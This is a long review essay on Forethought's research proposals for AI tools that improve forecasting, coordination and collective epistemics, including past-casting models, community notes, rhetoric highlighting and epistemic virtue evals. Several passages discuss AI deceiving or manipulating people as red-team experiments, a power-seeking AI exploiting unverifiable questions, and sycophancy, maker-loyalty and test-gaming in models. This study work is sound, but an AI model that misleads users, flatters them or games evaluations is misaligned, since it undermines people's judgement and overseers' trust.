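Researchers would use medium-range forecasts to learn which strategies might work for long-range ones. They would tell different systems to use different strategies, check that the systems did so, and compare the scores. People need to understand the lessons to judge whether they still apply over longer periods. "Arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" would be a usable finding, but a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody understands would not.

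Finnveden also wants researchers to instruct AI advisers to mislead people as subtly as they can. It would be somewhat reassuring if people still made good forecasts. If their forecasts were terrible, everybody should assume that an AI system with hidden aims could mislead them about long-range questions too.

The weak point is that skill at forecasting months ahead may not carry over to forecasting years ahead. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, noticed that large institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it. A forecaster who learned to predict that such plans won't happen would do well on three-month questions but could be badly wrong over ten years.

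Past-casting, which means asking a model to predict events that happened after its training data ends, could test such habits over longer periods. For example, a model trained on nothing written after 2010 could make ten-year forecasts that researchers could score immediately. Finnveden would like models whose training data ends 3, 30 or even 300 years ago.

This requires dating the training text. Researchers could check whether a page appears in an old copy of the web, read its metadata, or have an AI guess its date. Labelling a new page as old is the worse error because it can reveal the answer to the model, while the reverse only loses some data. Training a model on text in chronological order and saving copies along the way would produce a forecaster for each date. Finnveden didn't know whether the ordering would harm the model, or how to combine it with training on the same text several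 times. He wanted small trials early, because a company has to commit to the order before it starts an expensive training run.

### How three entries do against the filters in 2026

**Automatic question writing** passes the compute filter, but only partly passes the industry one. Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch had AI agents turn 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions and select 1,499. An expert checked 100 of these and found that 3 were unusable and that the software had answered 4 wrongly. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. Outside forecasters rejected about 8% of a different sample as flawed.

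More compute makes this method more useful, since better models can write and check more questions, but the results are less durable. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions and trained a small model that became competitive with much larger ones. They point out that any fixed set of questions loses value as newer models are trained on text that reveals the outcomes. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the same training recipe on a newer model that could search for its own evidence. The training improved the model's forecasts on one benchmark but made its probabilities worse on another.

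Ye and colleagues got much better results by training the model to search and forecast at several dates before each event. It then performed almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another trained model, from *Do Your Own Research* (2026), scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost per question. Specialized training may matter more for making forecasts cheaper than for making them better than those of the newest general models.

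Researchers also disagree about whether outcomes are the best thing to train on. When an event with a 10% chance happens, training on the outcome rewards the model for overconfidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices in busy prediction markets. Automatically written questions have no such prices. However, Ye and colleagues still got large gains from training on outcomes, despite the noise.

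Industry has become interested in this work. Amazon employees, for example, helped develop AlphaBet. But Coefficient Giving's support for the FutureSearch paper suggests that commercial demand wasn't enough to fund all of it.

**The logistics of past-casting** passes both filters more clearly. Extra compute doesn't solve the problem of dating web pages. Industry interest comes mainly from finance, where a model trained on data from after the test period makes a trading strategy look better than it is. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) and *DatedGPT* (2026) describe models with strict cut-off dates to avoid this.

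In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in chronological order and saved one for each year from 2013 to 2024. This partly answers Finnveden's question about ordering by showing that chronological training works, at least for small models. They write that models lose "very little" performance by avoiding knowledge of the future, which seems to understate the loss. Their largest model averaged 58% on seven common-sense tests, while a model of the same size without the restriction averaged 69%.

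Going back further is harder. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) could collect only 54 billion tokens of older text, while Kelly and colleagues used a trillion. On a test where guessing gets 25%, their model scored 36% and a 2019 model, GPT-2 XL, scored 49%. A model this weak isn't much use for comparing sophisticated reasoning strategies.

Models trained on old text can also pick up later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained only on text from before 1931, but according to Luo and colleagues, it can name who was US president in 1936. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, its makers plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens over longer periods. That would be close to the experiment Finnveden had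 in mind.

For shorter periods, researchers can use an existing model and control what it reads. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 prediction-market events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so an AI system can research an event as it looked on successive past dates. All 12 models tested forecast better with the research tools. This approach is useful for the medium range, but it can't provide the ten-year tests that made past-casting attractive.

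**Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth** probably pass both filters too. The medical study by Bean and colleagues showed that stronger AI doesn't automatically make its users better informed. Companies also have more reason to measure whether customers are satisfied than whether they are getting better at judging a treaty. One version, which Finnveden takes from Tom Davidson, is to train AI systems to manipulate people in experiments, see which techniques the systems use, and learn to detect those techniques.

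These experiments are slow because people already know what happened over the last five years, so researchers can't test their forecasts on those events. Measuring how AI advice affects people's two-year forecasts takes two years, which is a good reason to start early. By the time the results are in, the AI that gave the advice will be out of date, and newer systems may persuade people in different ways. The results that stay useful longest would therefore be about people, such as which misleading arguments they reliably miss.

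## Forethought's argument for building protective tools early

Finnveden wanted some projects to start early because they take years to pay off. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue more generally that having a protective tool even a few months earlier could matter a great deal if those months come at the right time. They are concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, and they consider rapid AI progress its greatest driver today.

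### Three clusters of tools

To deal with a danger, people have to see it coming and find a strategy, then agree on that strategy, then carry it out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe a cluster of AI applications for each of these three steps.

| Cluster | What it helps people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | understand the danger and find a strategy | forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophy |
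| Coordination-enabling | agree on the strategy | automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy |
| Risk-targeted | carry it out | automated AI safety research, information security, screening for pandemic viruses |

In a podcast interview with her colleague Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob called the risk-targeted group a bit of a cop-out, since it can include any tool that helps someone already working on a risk. Other applications could help indirectly. For example, AI that raises crop yields might prevent a war over food. The pair only guess that the most important applications fall within their clusters.

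Automated safety research is the most ambitious entry. If AI could do this research, making advanced AI safe in time might go from practically impossible to achievable with enough spending on computing power. But safety research would have to be automated early enough relative to research that makes AI more capable.

### Four levers

Negotiation software shows how outsiders might speed up a tool. In the version Vaintrob describes, each party has an AI delegate, and the delegates go through far more possible compromises than human negotiators have time for. Forethought names four levers:

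1. **Data and task evaluation.** Someone could collect examples of agreements that turned out well for all sides, or write a benchmark that scores proposed deals. Developers like to beat benchmarks, and a reliable automatic score lets a system practise on its own, as the Go program AlphaGo did.
2. **Scaffolding and further training.** A small group can adapt an existing model to the task. Even a short-lived improvement could be useful during a critical period or help produce data for later systems.
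3. **Allocation of compute.** As AI takes over research, progress in each field will depend more on how much computing power people give it. Advocates could persuade AI companies and governments to reserve some for negotiation tools.
4. **Barriers that aren't about AI.** Diplomats may need a better interface, stronger privacy protections, or a supplier they trust.

The list leaves out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architectures, because improvements there tend to help every application at once.

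Scaffolding may have the largest immediate effect. Vaintrob, speaking from memory, cited Epoch research from around late 2023 in which this kind of improvement raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The models of that time were much weaker. Changing how a foreign ministry works takes far longer, so anyone who wants the ministry to use AI negotiators in three years may have to start making those changes before the software is any good.

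### What a few months can change

Companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences. Suppose, in an invented timeline, that AI becomes able to help an amateur disguise an order for one in month 17, and that the market would not supply software that detects the disguise until month 20. A small group tries to make the software available five months earlier.

| Invented case | Danger arrives | Protection in use | Months unprotected |
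|---|---|---|---|
| The group does nothing | month 17 | month 20 | 3 |
| The group succeeds | month 17 | month 15 | 0 |
| It succeeds, but companies take four months to install the software | month 17 | month 19 | 2 |
| It succeeds, but the danger comes early | month 10 | month 15 | 5, down from 10 |
| It succeeds, but the danger comes late | month 24 | month 15 | 0, as it would have been anyway |

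If the group succeeds and companies install the software at once, its product covers the three months that matter, even though it has no value after month 20, when the market's version appears.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put a lot of weight on making a protection arrive before the danger it guards against, when it would otherwise have come after. This order is crucial if somebody will attack as soon as it becomes possible. But if an attack is about equally likely in every unprotected month, shortening the unprotected period from ten months to five does more good than shortening it from three to zero, even though the danger still comes first. In either case, speeding up a protection can't remove more unprotected months than there would otherwise have been. Builders therefore need some idea of which protections will arrive late, and the paper doesn't estimate this for any real pair of technologies.

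Rapid progress makes each month more valuable, because models may improve a lot in that time. Vaintrob thought a boost that lasted only from one generation of GPT models to the next could be worth having. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) extends this concern with the order of events to AI's wider effects, since the world may have changed greatly before the biggest dangers arrive.

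Slowing down the dangerous technology would also lengthen the lead. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up protection because it provokes less opposition and doesn't need general agreement. If one company gives up a lucrative line of research, another can take it over, whereas anyone can start work on screening software. Because no agreement is needed, others also can't easily stop a well-meaning group that speeds up something harmful.

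### Should 30% of the field do this?

In March 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on these applications. They thought the share could easily exceed half once the applications became very important. A reader was struck by the figure's "unassuming brazenness" in *Expanding EA's AI builder community*. Vaintrob called the 30% figure "just a loose number" and said it meant at least a fivefold increase, which would imply that at most 6% of the field was focusing on the applications at the time.

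One of Forethought's reasons is that someone who automates a useful kind of research can direct far more work than she could do herself. This is a good reason if the automation succeeds and wouldn't have happened just as soon without her, but that is disputed.

They also think the area is under-explored relative to its importance. That is a reason for the next few people to join, but each extra person presumably adds less as the area fills up. Without an estimate of how quickly that added value falls, the same reasoning could support 10% or 50%.

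There is also room for many people to build applications in parallel, whereas people in politics compete to influence a small number of decisions. Such parallel work is possible on datasets and scaffolding, but much less so on compute, where success means persuading the leaders of a few AI companies and governments, whom everyone in AI policy already wants to persuade.

Forethought advises specialists to automate their own work by picking out self-contained tasks, standardising documents and keeping examples of good work for training AI. A biosecurity researcher who spent much of her week on this might count toward the 30%. If people can take part without changing jobs, the proposal is less drastic than it sounds and the 30% is easier to reach, though it is harder to check whether that has happened.

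Some of the paper's other advice weighs against building early. Vaintrob compares certain current work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way, and this could apply to a protective tool that next year's models will build in an afternoon. The paper's reasons support moving more people into the area, where very few work now, but they fall far short of justifying a specific percentage.

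### Would it happen anyway?

Markets or newer models may overtake outsiders' work. Companies may also respond to a charity's tool by investing elsewhere, in which case the charity only replaces work someone else would have done.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that this limits what outsiders can achieve, but argue that markets may take a year or two to adjust and that the head start needs to last only long enough to help with a major challenge. They recommend focusing on tools that few customers will pay for and on work that AI can't speed up much, such as biological experiments. They expect that outsiders can speed up obviously profitable or fashionable applications by only weeks or months, but could speed up neglected ones by many months or even years.

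This reply is fairly convincing, but outsiders who follow the advice will often pick tools that are hard to get people to use, because companies tend to neglect tools whose users have little money or are slow to buy, such as government officials. Vaintrob worried about adoption throughout the interview. She and Moorhouse imagined looking back in ten years at a shiny AI negotiator that nobody was using.

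### Would it speed up AI in general?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the effect on AI timelines depends on the tool. Negotiation software, for example, is peripheral to AI research. It could bring transformative AI sooner by adding to the hype, or delay it by taking talented people away from other AI work, but both effects are probably very small.

Automated research is different because methods developed in one field may help automate others. Here Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool early with how much better prepared the world would be if all AI came a little later, but it doesn't make that comparison, partly because people disagree so much about how much harm faster AI would do. In the hypothetical timeline, the screening software would lose its two-month lead if the same work also brought the dangerous ability forward by two months.

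The problem also applies to epistemic tools. A commenter on a later Forethought article pointed out that good research is largely a matter of identifying the problem and working out what the evidence implies. Making AI better at this in general would also make it better at AI research, though the commenter doubted that the trade-off was as bad as one for one. Forethought therefore has a good answer for negotiation software, but for AI that reasons better about everything, it has only a method of weighing the drawbacks.

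### Would it help the wrong people coordinate?

Coordination tools could also help people plot a coup. The 2025 paper warns that small cliques could use these tools to gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents. Moorhouse described one such commitment, in which a state connects a language model to the news and has it retaliate automatically if a rival does something forbidden. Vaintrob suggested treating anyone who credibly commits to breaking the law as if they had already broken it. That might deter a company, but it would do little against a foreign government.

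The fullest reply is in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from April 2026, which adds price-fixing, crime rings and collusion among AI companies to the dangers. It makes three points:

- The benefits are very large. Rival developers may need such tools in order to agree to be cautious, and the rest of society could use them to organise against a clique.
- Somebody will almost certainly build the tools at some point, perhaps with less thought for the risks.
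- Some versions leave little room for misuse, such as software that helps a group reach a decision in the open.

The claim that the tools are nearly inevitable is in tension with the claim that outsiders can speed them up, though both can be true. If the tools will be built anyway, early work may matter mostly because it affects which version people get.

Whether the tools help society organise against cliques depends on who gets them first. Forethought expects businesses to adopt them sooner than governments and the public, and wealthy groups to benefit most by default. But small groups with clear interests often find it easy to work together already, so large groups may have more to gain. Tools that enable secrecy seem to merit the most caution. Conspirators have to worry about betrayal, and a tool that lets them test each other's loyalty confidentially would remove one of the main constraints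 on them. Forethought isn't sure which versions of the tools are safe to speed up, and asks for more analysis.

### When AI builds the tools

In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden revised the argument in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. Around 2024, they write, the main obstacle to epistemic tools was the quality of the models. By 2026 it was increasingly that nobody had put in the work to build tools that existing models could support. As AI takes over that work, they expect other things to run short:

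- **Compute.** AI researchers need computing power to think, run experiments and train specialised systems, so the best tools may come from whoever can pay for the most of it.
- **Adoption and trust.** An excellent tool achieves nothing if the right people don't use it.
- **Ground truth.** Where it is missing, developers could ask people to judge a tool's quality, but human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes everything else cheaper.

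The last shortage also limits how much progress extra compute can bring. In a November 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, James Tillman discusses models that keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. A model that trained on at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task might still gain from using a million. Tillman expects these gains to be largest in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a system can easily recognise small steps forward. By spending heavily on compute, a rich government might therefore make a great deal of progress in mathematics but much less in moral philosophy.

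All this lowers the value of scaffolding more than that of the other 2025 levers, since AI will soon write it. It becomes more valuable to persuade well-funded organisations to use compute for epistemics, and to collect data that only people can supply. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest gathering human judgements about which decisions were wise, or recording researchers' internal discussions. Both take human time however fast AI becomes, so it makes sense to start collecting this data now.

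### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

If nobody can measure whether a tool leads people to the truth, developers will improve it by some other measure. Forethought calls the result "epistemic misalignment", meaning that a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth in ways they fail to detect. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The missing measure only holds the tool back at first, but it becomes dangerous once developers find a method that makes the tool powerful and points it in the wrong direction. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden give the example of humanity handing the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that are.

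Using AI to judge AI may not help. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI judge wrongly favours one kind of argument in 2% of cases and helps train the next judge. After five generations, the error rate would fall below 0.1% if each generation halved it, but reach about 15% if each increased it by half. Without ground truth, nobody can tell which is happening. This can go wrong even if the tool has no aims of its own, though a power-seeking AI system could exploit every question people couldn't check.

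Trust lock-in, the other main danger, could happen even when a better tool exists, because people adopt tools they trust and wide adoption builds further trust. Somebody with an agenda could exploit this by building a seemingly neutral adviser. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think a more likely cause may be a mediocre early product that promotes itself and disparages its rivals because this is good for business. In *AI for epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar return to Finnveden's worry that people who reason badly may not recognise a better method, and point to cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* imagines a more fragmented outcome, in which each camp relies on AI that shares its existing beliefs.

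General chatbots may already be in the strongest position. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe that language models now determine much of the information people receive and often replace search engines. These researchers work at Google, whose assistant is an obvious candidate to be an established tool that people are slow to leave.

Getting early versions into use, as Forethought advises, appears to make lock-in more likely. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be bad if only careless developers competed for that advantage. This is reasonable, but careful developers can also build a bad tool, especially before anyone knows how to test one. The article's other recommendations matter more here. It calls for tools that outsiders can inspect, built by organisations whose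 incentives match the public interest. Since such organisations rarely have much money, they could test and rate the tools that richer companies build.

### Forecasting, misinformation and philosophy

Forecasting is the easiest of the article's three examples. Because forecasts can be checked against ground truth, AI developers can improve forecasters with little risk of epistemic misalignment, and a good track record should attract users. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden would invest in data, particularly the models with strict historical cut-offs that Finnveden wanted for past-casting. Only a very widely trusted forecaster would have the added problem that its predictions change what happens.

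But a forecasting system's track record may cover the wrong questions. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting for public epistemics* notes that valuable questions tend to be hard and need something closer to a research project than a few hours' work. An excellent record on short-range questions could also give users misplaced confidence in a system's long-range forecasts.

Forethought's main worry about software that tracks misinformation is trust lock-in, since a tool that most people accept as a judge of truth has enormous influence. Building such a tool well has required editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automation makes the problem worse because it relies more on compute, which is available to anyone who can pay. Forethought concludes that responsible developers may need to start sooner and get their tools adopted early,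 with methods open to inspection.

Conceptual research, including philosophy, is the hardest case. When an AI system offers a new way to think about consciousness, people are poor at telling whether it improves their understanding or just feels satisfying. Training a system on their approval could easily make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest looking for ways for a system to improve by practicing against itself, with some reason to think the practice leads toward truth, but they don't have such a method. They worry that too few people will use most of their tools, but with tools for conceptual research they also worry that people will adopt them too easily.

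A commenter on the Forethought article wanted it to state how much risk would remain, worrying that leaders of AI companies might otherwise read it and think the problem manageable. The commenter thought high confidence would require solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what philosophy is and how it makes progress. One of the authors replied that the proposals were meant to improve the odds and that success would still depend partly on luck, but didn't give a figure for the remaining risk. The author also doubted that solving metaphilosophy would be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well. For this risk, the author thought slower AI development, including a global pause, would probably help.

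## Forethought's sketches for collective epistemics

Forethought published its sketch on collective epistemics, which contains five designs, on 25 December 2025 and launched the full series the following February. It started the series with easier questions than those in philosophy, where AI tools are risky because people can't check the answers. The easier questions include whether a post leaves out something important and whether a paper says what an article claims it does.

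| Design | What goes in | What the user sees | A suggested first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | any post or web page | a small card with context that most readers would find helpful | better note-writing bots for X |
| Rhetoric highlighting | a text that someone is reading or writing | marked sentences with one-line explanations | a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the claim |
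| Reliability tracking | a public figure's past statements | ratings for each type of claim, with warnings | ratings of technology pundits |
| Epistemic virtue evals | an AI model | a leaderboard of models | a test of a single virtue, such as resistance to flattery |
| Provenance tracing | a claim | a tree of the sources behind it, or a one-screen summary | software that splits documents into tagged claims |

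### Community notes for everything

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Forethought wants to extend this to the whole internet. AI systems would write the notes and link each one to a longer report with sources. Another AI system would predict whether a broad range of readers would find a note helpful, given who reads that site. Notes could then appear before anyone had rated them, and readers' reactions would help improve the predictions. Bots already write some notes on X, but people still decide which appear.

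X's method for choosing notes is the best-tested part of the design. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by company staff that uses the feature's original name, explain how it works. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. The software predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

- *μ* is the general level, or how readily people rate notes as helpful overall.
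- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for a generous rater.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, the helpfulness that the other three parts don't explain.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the viewpoint match. It is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative if they lean opposite ways.

The software estimates viewpoints by finding the values that best fit everyone's past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its note term was at least 0.40. X labelled it unhelpful if the term was −0.08 or below, and notes in between needed more ratings.

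The software also penalizes large values, by 0.15 times the square of the note term but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. Suppose the general level is 0.2, the rater terms are zero, and ten people with a viewpoint of +1 all rate a note helpful. That leaves 0.8 to explain. The penalty is smallest when a sixth of this, about 0.13, goes into the note term and the rest into the viewpoint match, so the note stays hidden even though all ten raters approved of it.

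The table compares that note with two others. It fixes the viewpoints at +1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic simple, but the real system estimates everything together.

| Helpful ratings from viewpoint +1 | Helpful ratings from viewpoint −1 | Share helpful | Note term | Does it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | nobody rated it | 100% | 0.13 | no |
| 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.24 | no |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.52 | yes |

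X's first version required 84% of ratings to be helpful. That rule would have reversed all three results, showing the two notes that only one side supported and hiding the one that both sides supported.

In a survey experiment in December 2021, notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for the 84% rule. In a second survey the following April, the figure for the new method was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The notes had no significant effect on whether people called the post accurate. The researchers suspect that people accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses some larger truth.

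The method measures agreement, which isn't the same as truth. Jay Baxter, Keith Coleman and colleagues defend this choice in *The Making of Community Notes*, an undated interview. Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, says that people who usually disagree tend to agree only on accurate notes, such as one pointing out that a video of a bombing is two years old. A note they can't agree on doesn't appear, even if it is right. Coleman, X's vice president of product, thinks there may be little point in showing people a correct note that they consider unfair, since they won't learn from it and will trust the system less.

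This will be harder to do outside X. The software needs data on how people rated earlier notes, and even on X the average note in the early data had only about ten ratings. Most web pages would get fewer. AI predictions could make up for the missing ratings, but a page with few raters would also have few people to correct the predictions.

### Rhetoric highlighting

Community notes usually deal with serious errors. Rhetoric highlighting would also catch minor ones, such as loaded language, selective quotation and "motte-and-bailey" arguments, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The software would work in five steps:

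1. Split the text into claims, including those it only implies.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from any works it cites, and other background.
3. Look for each type of rhetorical problem.
4. Judge how serious each problem is.
5. Choose which ones to show, so that the reader doesn't see the same complaint ten times.

Minor problems would get a subtle underline, and readers could hide whole categories of problems. Writers could run the same checks on their drafts, much as programmers use software to catch mistakes in code. Forethought expects the early users to be people who read critically for a living, such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists.

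False alarms would be a big problem. Forethought assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each. If 5% of these 600 sentences are misleading, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it would flag 27 misleading sentences and 57 others, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. Most readers would probably turn it off within a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about six false alarms, which seems tolerable, but that requires some agreement on what counts as manipulative, since a sentence like "This dam could kill thousands of people" uses emotional language but may also be true.

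The citation checker avoids most of this. It compares a claim with a specific passage and shows the two side by side, so the reader can see within seconds whether the warning is fair. That probably makes it the best first product of the five designs.

### Reliability tracking

The difficult part of rating public figures on their past statements is turning ordinary speech into something that software can score.

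Forethought's best guess for scoring pundits' vague predictions is to take a weighted average over the plausible meanings. Say a pundit predicted that AI would "transform the law" by 2026. The software might give 60% weight to most law firms using AI and 40% to most lawyers losing their jobs. If only the first came true, the prediction would score 0.6, while a plain prediction that most lawyers would lose their jobs would score zero. Averaging is reasonable for one claim, but it could reward vagueness, because a claim with one safe meaning always earns partial credit.

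People could also raise their scores by saying only boring things or by deleting predictions that turned out badly. Forethought would separately record who deletes old statements and who makes interesting claims. A leaderboard could then combine reliability with novelty, but someone would have to choose how much weight to give novelty, and that choice could easily change who comes top.

Two of the suggested versions would avoid most of the fighting over scores. An organisation could use one internally to find out whose predictions its managers should listen to. The other would track which features of an academic study make it more likely to replicate and whether abstracts accurately describe the results. Replication attempts provide a ground truth that political commentary often lacks.

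### Epistemic virtue evals

Epistemic virtue evals would test whether an AI model deserves a user's trust, beyond whether it gets facts right. "Evals" is the industry's word for standardised tests of models. Forethought suggests measuring several qualities:

- **Loyalty to its maker.** Testers give the model two identical scenarios and swap which company is responsible. They then check whether it systematically goes easier on the company that built it.
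- **Sycophancy,** or telling users what they want to hear. Testers ask the same question from users with opposite views and see whether the answer moves.
- **Calibration.** About 70% of the claims to which a model gives a 70% probability should be true.
- **Clarity.** The model loses points for hedging so much that it commits to nothing.
- **Thoroughness.** It should cover a subject in as much detail as the context calls for.
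- **Precision.** In a "pedantic mode", software lists everything that a careful reader might take the model to be claiming, and checks each item against sources.

A major advantage of the swapping tests is that nobody needs to know the right answer. If a model calls a safety policy adequate when it is attributed to the model's own maker, but calls the same policy weak when it is attributed to a rival, at least one of the answers is biased. But a model can be consistent and wrong both times, so these tests only catch some failures.

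Forethought doesn't expect most people to look up the results, but journalists might, and developers could use the tests in training. Training on the tests creates a Goodhart's law risk, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time to keep models from learning to pass one particular version. These changes make scores harder to compare from year to year. Clarity and precision can also conflict, because a sentence with no possible false reading often needs several qualifications, and a tester who wants a crisp answer may mark it down for them.

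The Collective Intelligence Project's Weval already lets communities write their own tests, so this design has an existing tool to build on. It also needs the fewest users of the five designs, because a handful of developers and well-informed journalists could be enough.

### Provenance tracing

Provenance tracing would let readers follow a claim back to the data or judgements it rests on. Software would split documents into single claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow citations, guess at connections the writer left out, and carry reliability scores from the original sources to the claims that rest on them. A public database would store the results, and people could endorse or object to individual links.

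This would be valuable when, for example, five articles report the same discovery and each has an 80% chance of being right. If the reporters worked independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all copied one press release, the chance is 20%, but a reader still sees five articles. The software would also look for circular citations, such as a blog citing a newspaper that got the story from that blog.

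But errors would compound from link to link, as they do across the steps of an argument split among Ought's helpers. Forethought mentions this risk and sees no other obvious technical obstacle. It worries more that builders would get little feedback along the way, because the whole system is complicated and most useful when it covers almost everything. It therefore recommends starting with parts that are useful alone, such as a map of the claims in a field where AI assistants need to be especially reliable. The Future of Life Foundation's epistemic stack is a more developed plan for similar infrastructure.

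Forethought also hopes to put pressure on AI companies. If the system gave low trust scores to AI answers without sources, companies would have a reason to make their models cite sources. This would work only once enough people used the system for low scores to harm the companies.

### What the tools would cost

Forethought guesses that an AI model would write about 1,000 tokens to deal with one tweet, including deciding whether it needs a note at all, though it considers anything between 100 and 10,000 tokens plausible. It estimates that this would cost $0.01 to $0.10 per tweet with a high-quality model.

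Rhetoric highlighting needs far more. Forethought assumes five calls to a model for each sentence, with 1,000 tokens per call:

30 pages × 20 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3,000,000 tokens an hour

Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

Prices at the end of 2026 vary widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10 (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The table assumes that the model writes all the tokens for a tweet, as in Forethought's estimate, and that it reads four-fifths of the tokens for the other two tasks.

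| Task | Tokens | Forethought's estimate | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note on one tweet | 1,000 | $0.01 to $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.01 | $0.0005 |
| Highlighting for an hour's reading | 3,000,000 | $1 to hundreds of dollars | $43 | $11 | $0.54 |
| A track record of 300 claims | 600,000 | cents to hundreds of dollars | $8.64 | $2.16 | $0.11 |

Notes on popular posts have always been cheap. Highlighting for an hour every day would cost about $200 a year with Luna and nearly $4,000 with Sol, so it has become affordable for some people if the cheapest model is good enough, which depends on its false alarms. Most people also read things that others are reading, so one markup can serve many readers. Marking up a page with Sol costs about 36 cents, which is trivial for a newspaper article with 10,000 readers.

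The estimates probably leave out the cost of reading cited sources, which is necessary to check a citation properly. Reading a 20,000-token paper with Sol costs another 4 cents, so a page with ten such citations would cost more to check than to highlight. Even so, cost is no longer the main obstacle to building most of these tools.

### From low honesty to high honesty

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people say in public, more than from helping individual readers. It describes two equilibria for honesty, similar to those for corruption, which tend to persist because of how people respond to each other. In a high-honesty society, a lie is unusual enough to be worth investigating and damages the liar, so honesty is generally the best policy. Lying often benefits the liar in a low-honesty society, because people expect lies and barely punish them.

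A liar should expect to lose by lying if the chance of exposure times the harm exposure would do to them is greater than the gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lie gains a politician 10 points of support and has a 40% chance of being exposed in either society.

| Situation | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure | Expected cost | Does a lie worth 10 points pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-honesty society | 40% | 50 | 20 | no |
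| Low-honesty society | 40% | 15 | 6 | yes |
| Low-honesty society with a modest tool | 60% | 15 | 9 | yes |
| Low-honesty society with a very good tool | 80% | 15 | 12 | no |
| Very good tool, but voters hardly care | 80% | 5 | 4 | yes |

The modest tool exposes 50% more lies but leaves her incentive to lie in place. The very good tool makes honesty the better strategy for her, and once lies become rarer, voters may punish them more, which would keep the society honest even if the tool later got worse. Forethought's argument is coherent, and it explains why a small improvement could achieve little while a somewhat larger one achieves a lot. But the tools can't do this alone, because if voters hardly care about lies, even certain exposure would lose the politician only 5 points.

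Forethought thinks a society could settle into either an honest state or a dishonest one while new technology is changing it, so tools that arrive during that period could have a lasting effect. It prefers the honest state partly because of existential risk. Unscrupulous people would find it harder to gain power through deception, and society could more easily see which actions risk a catastrophe. Both reasons are plausible, but people with other aims could also take advantage of the same period. Forethought later warned that malicious actors could use AI to disrupt people's understanding of the world.

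There is a little evidence for the first step. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note were significantly less likely to share the post, which reduces what its author gains from misleading people. The whole argument depends on authors then becoming more honest, which the study didn't measure.

### Who would have to use them

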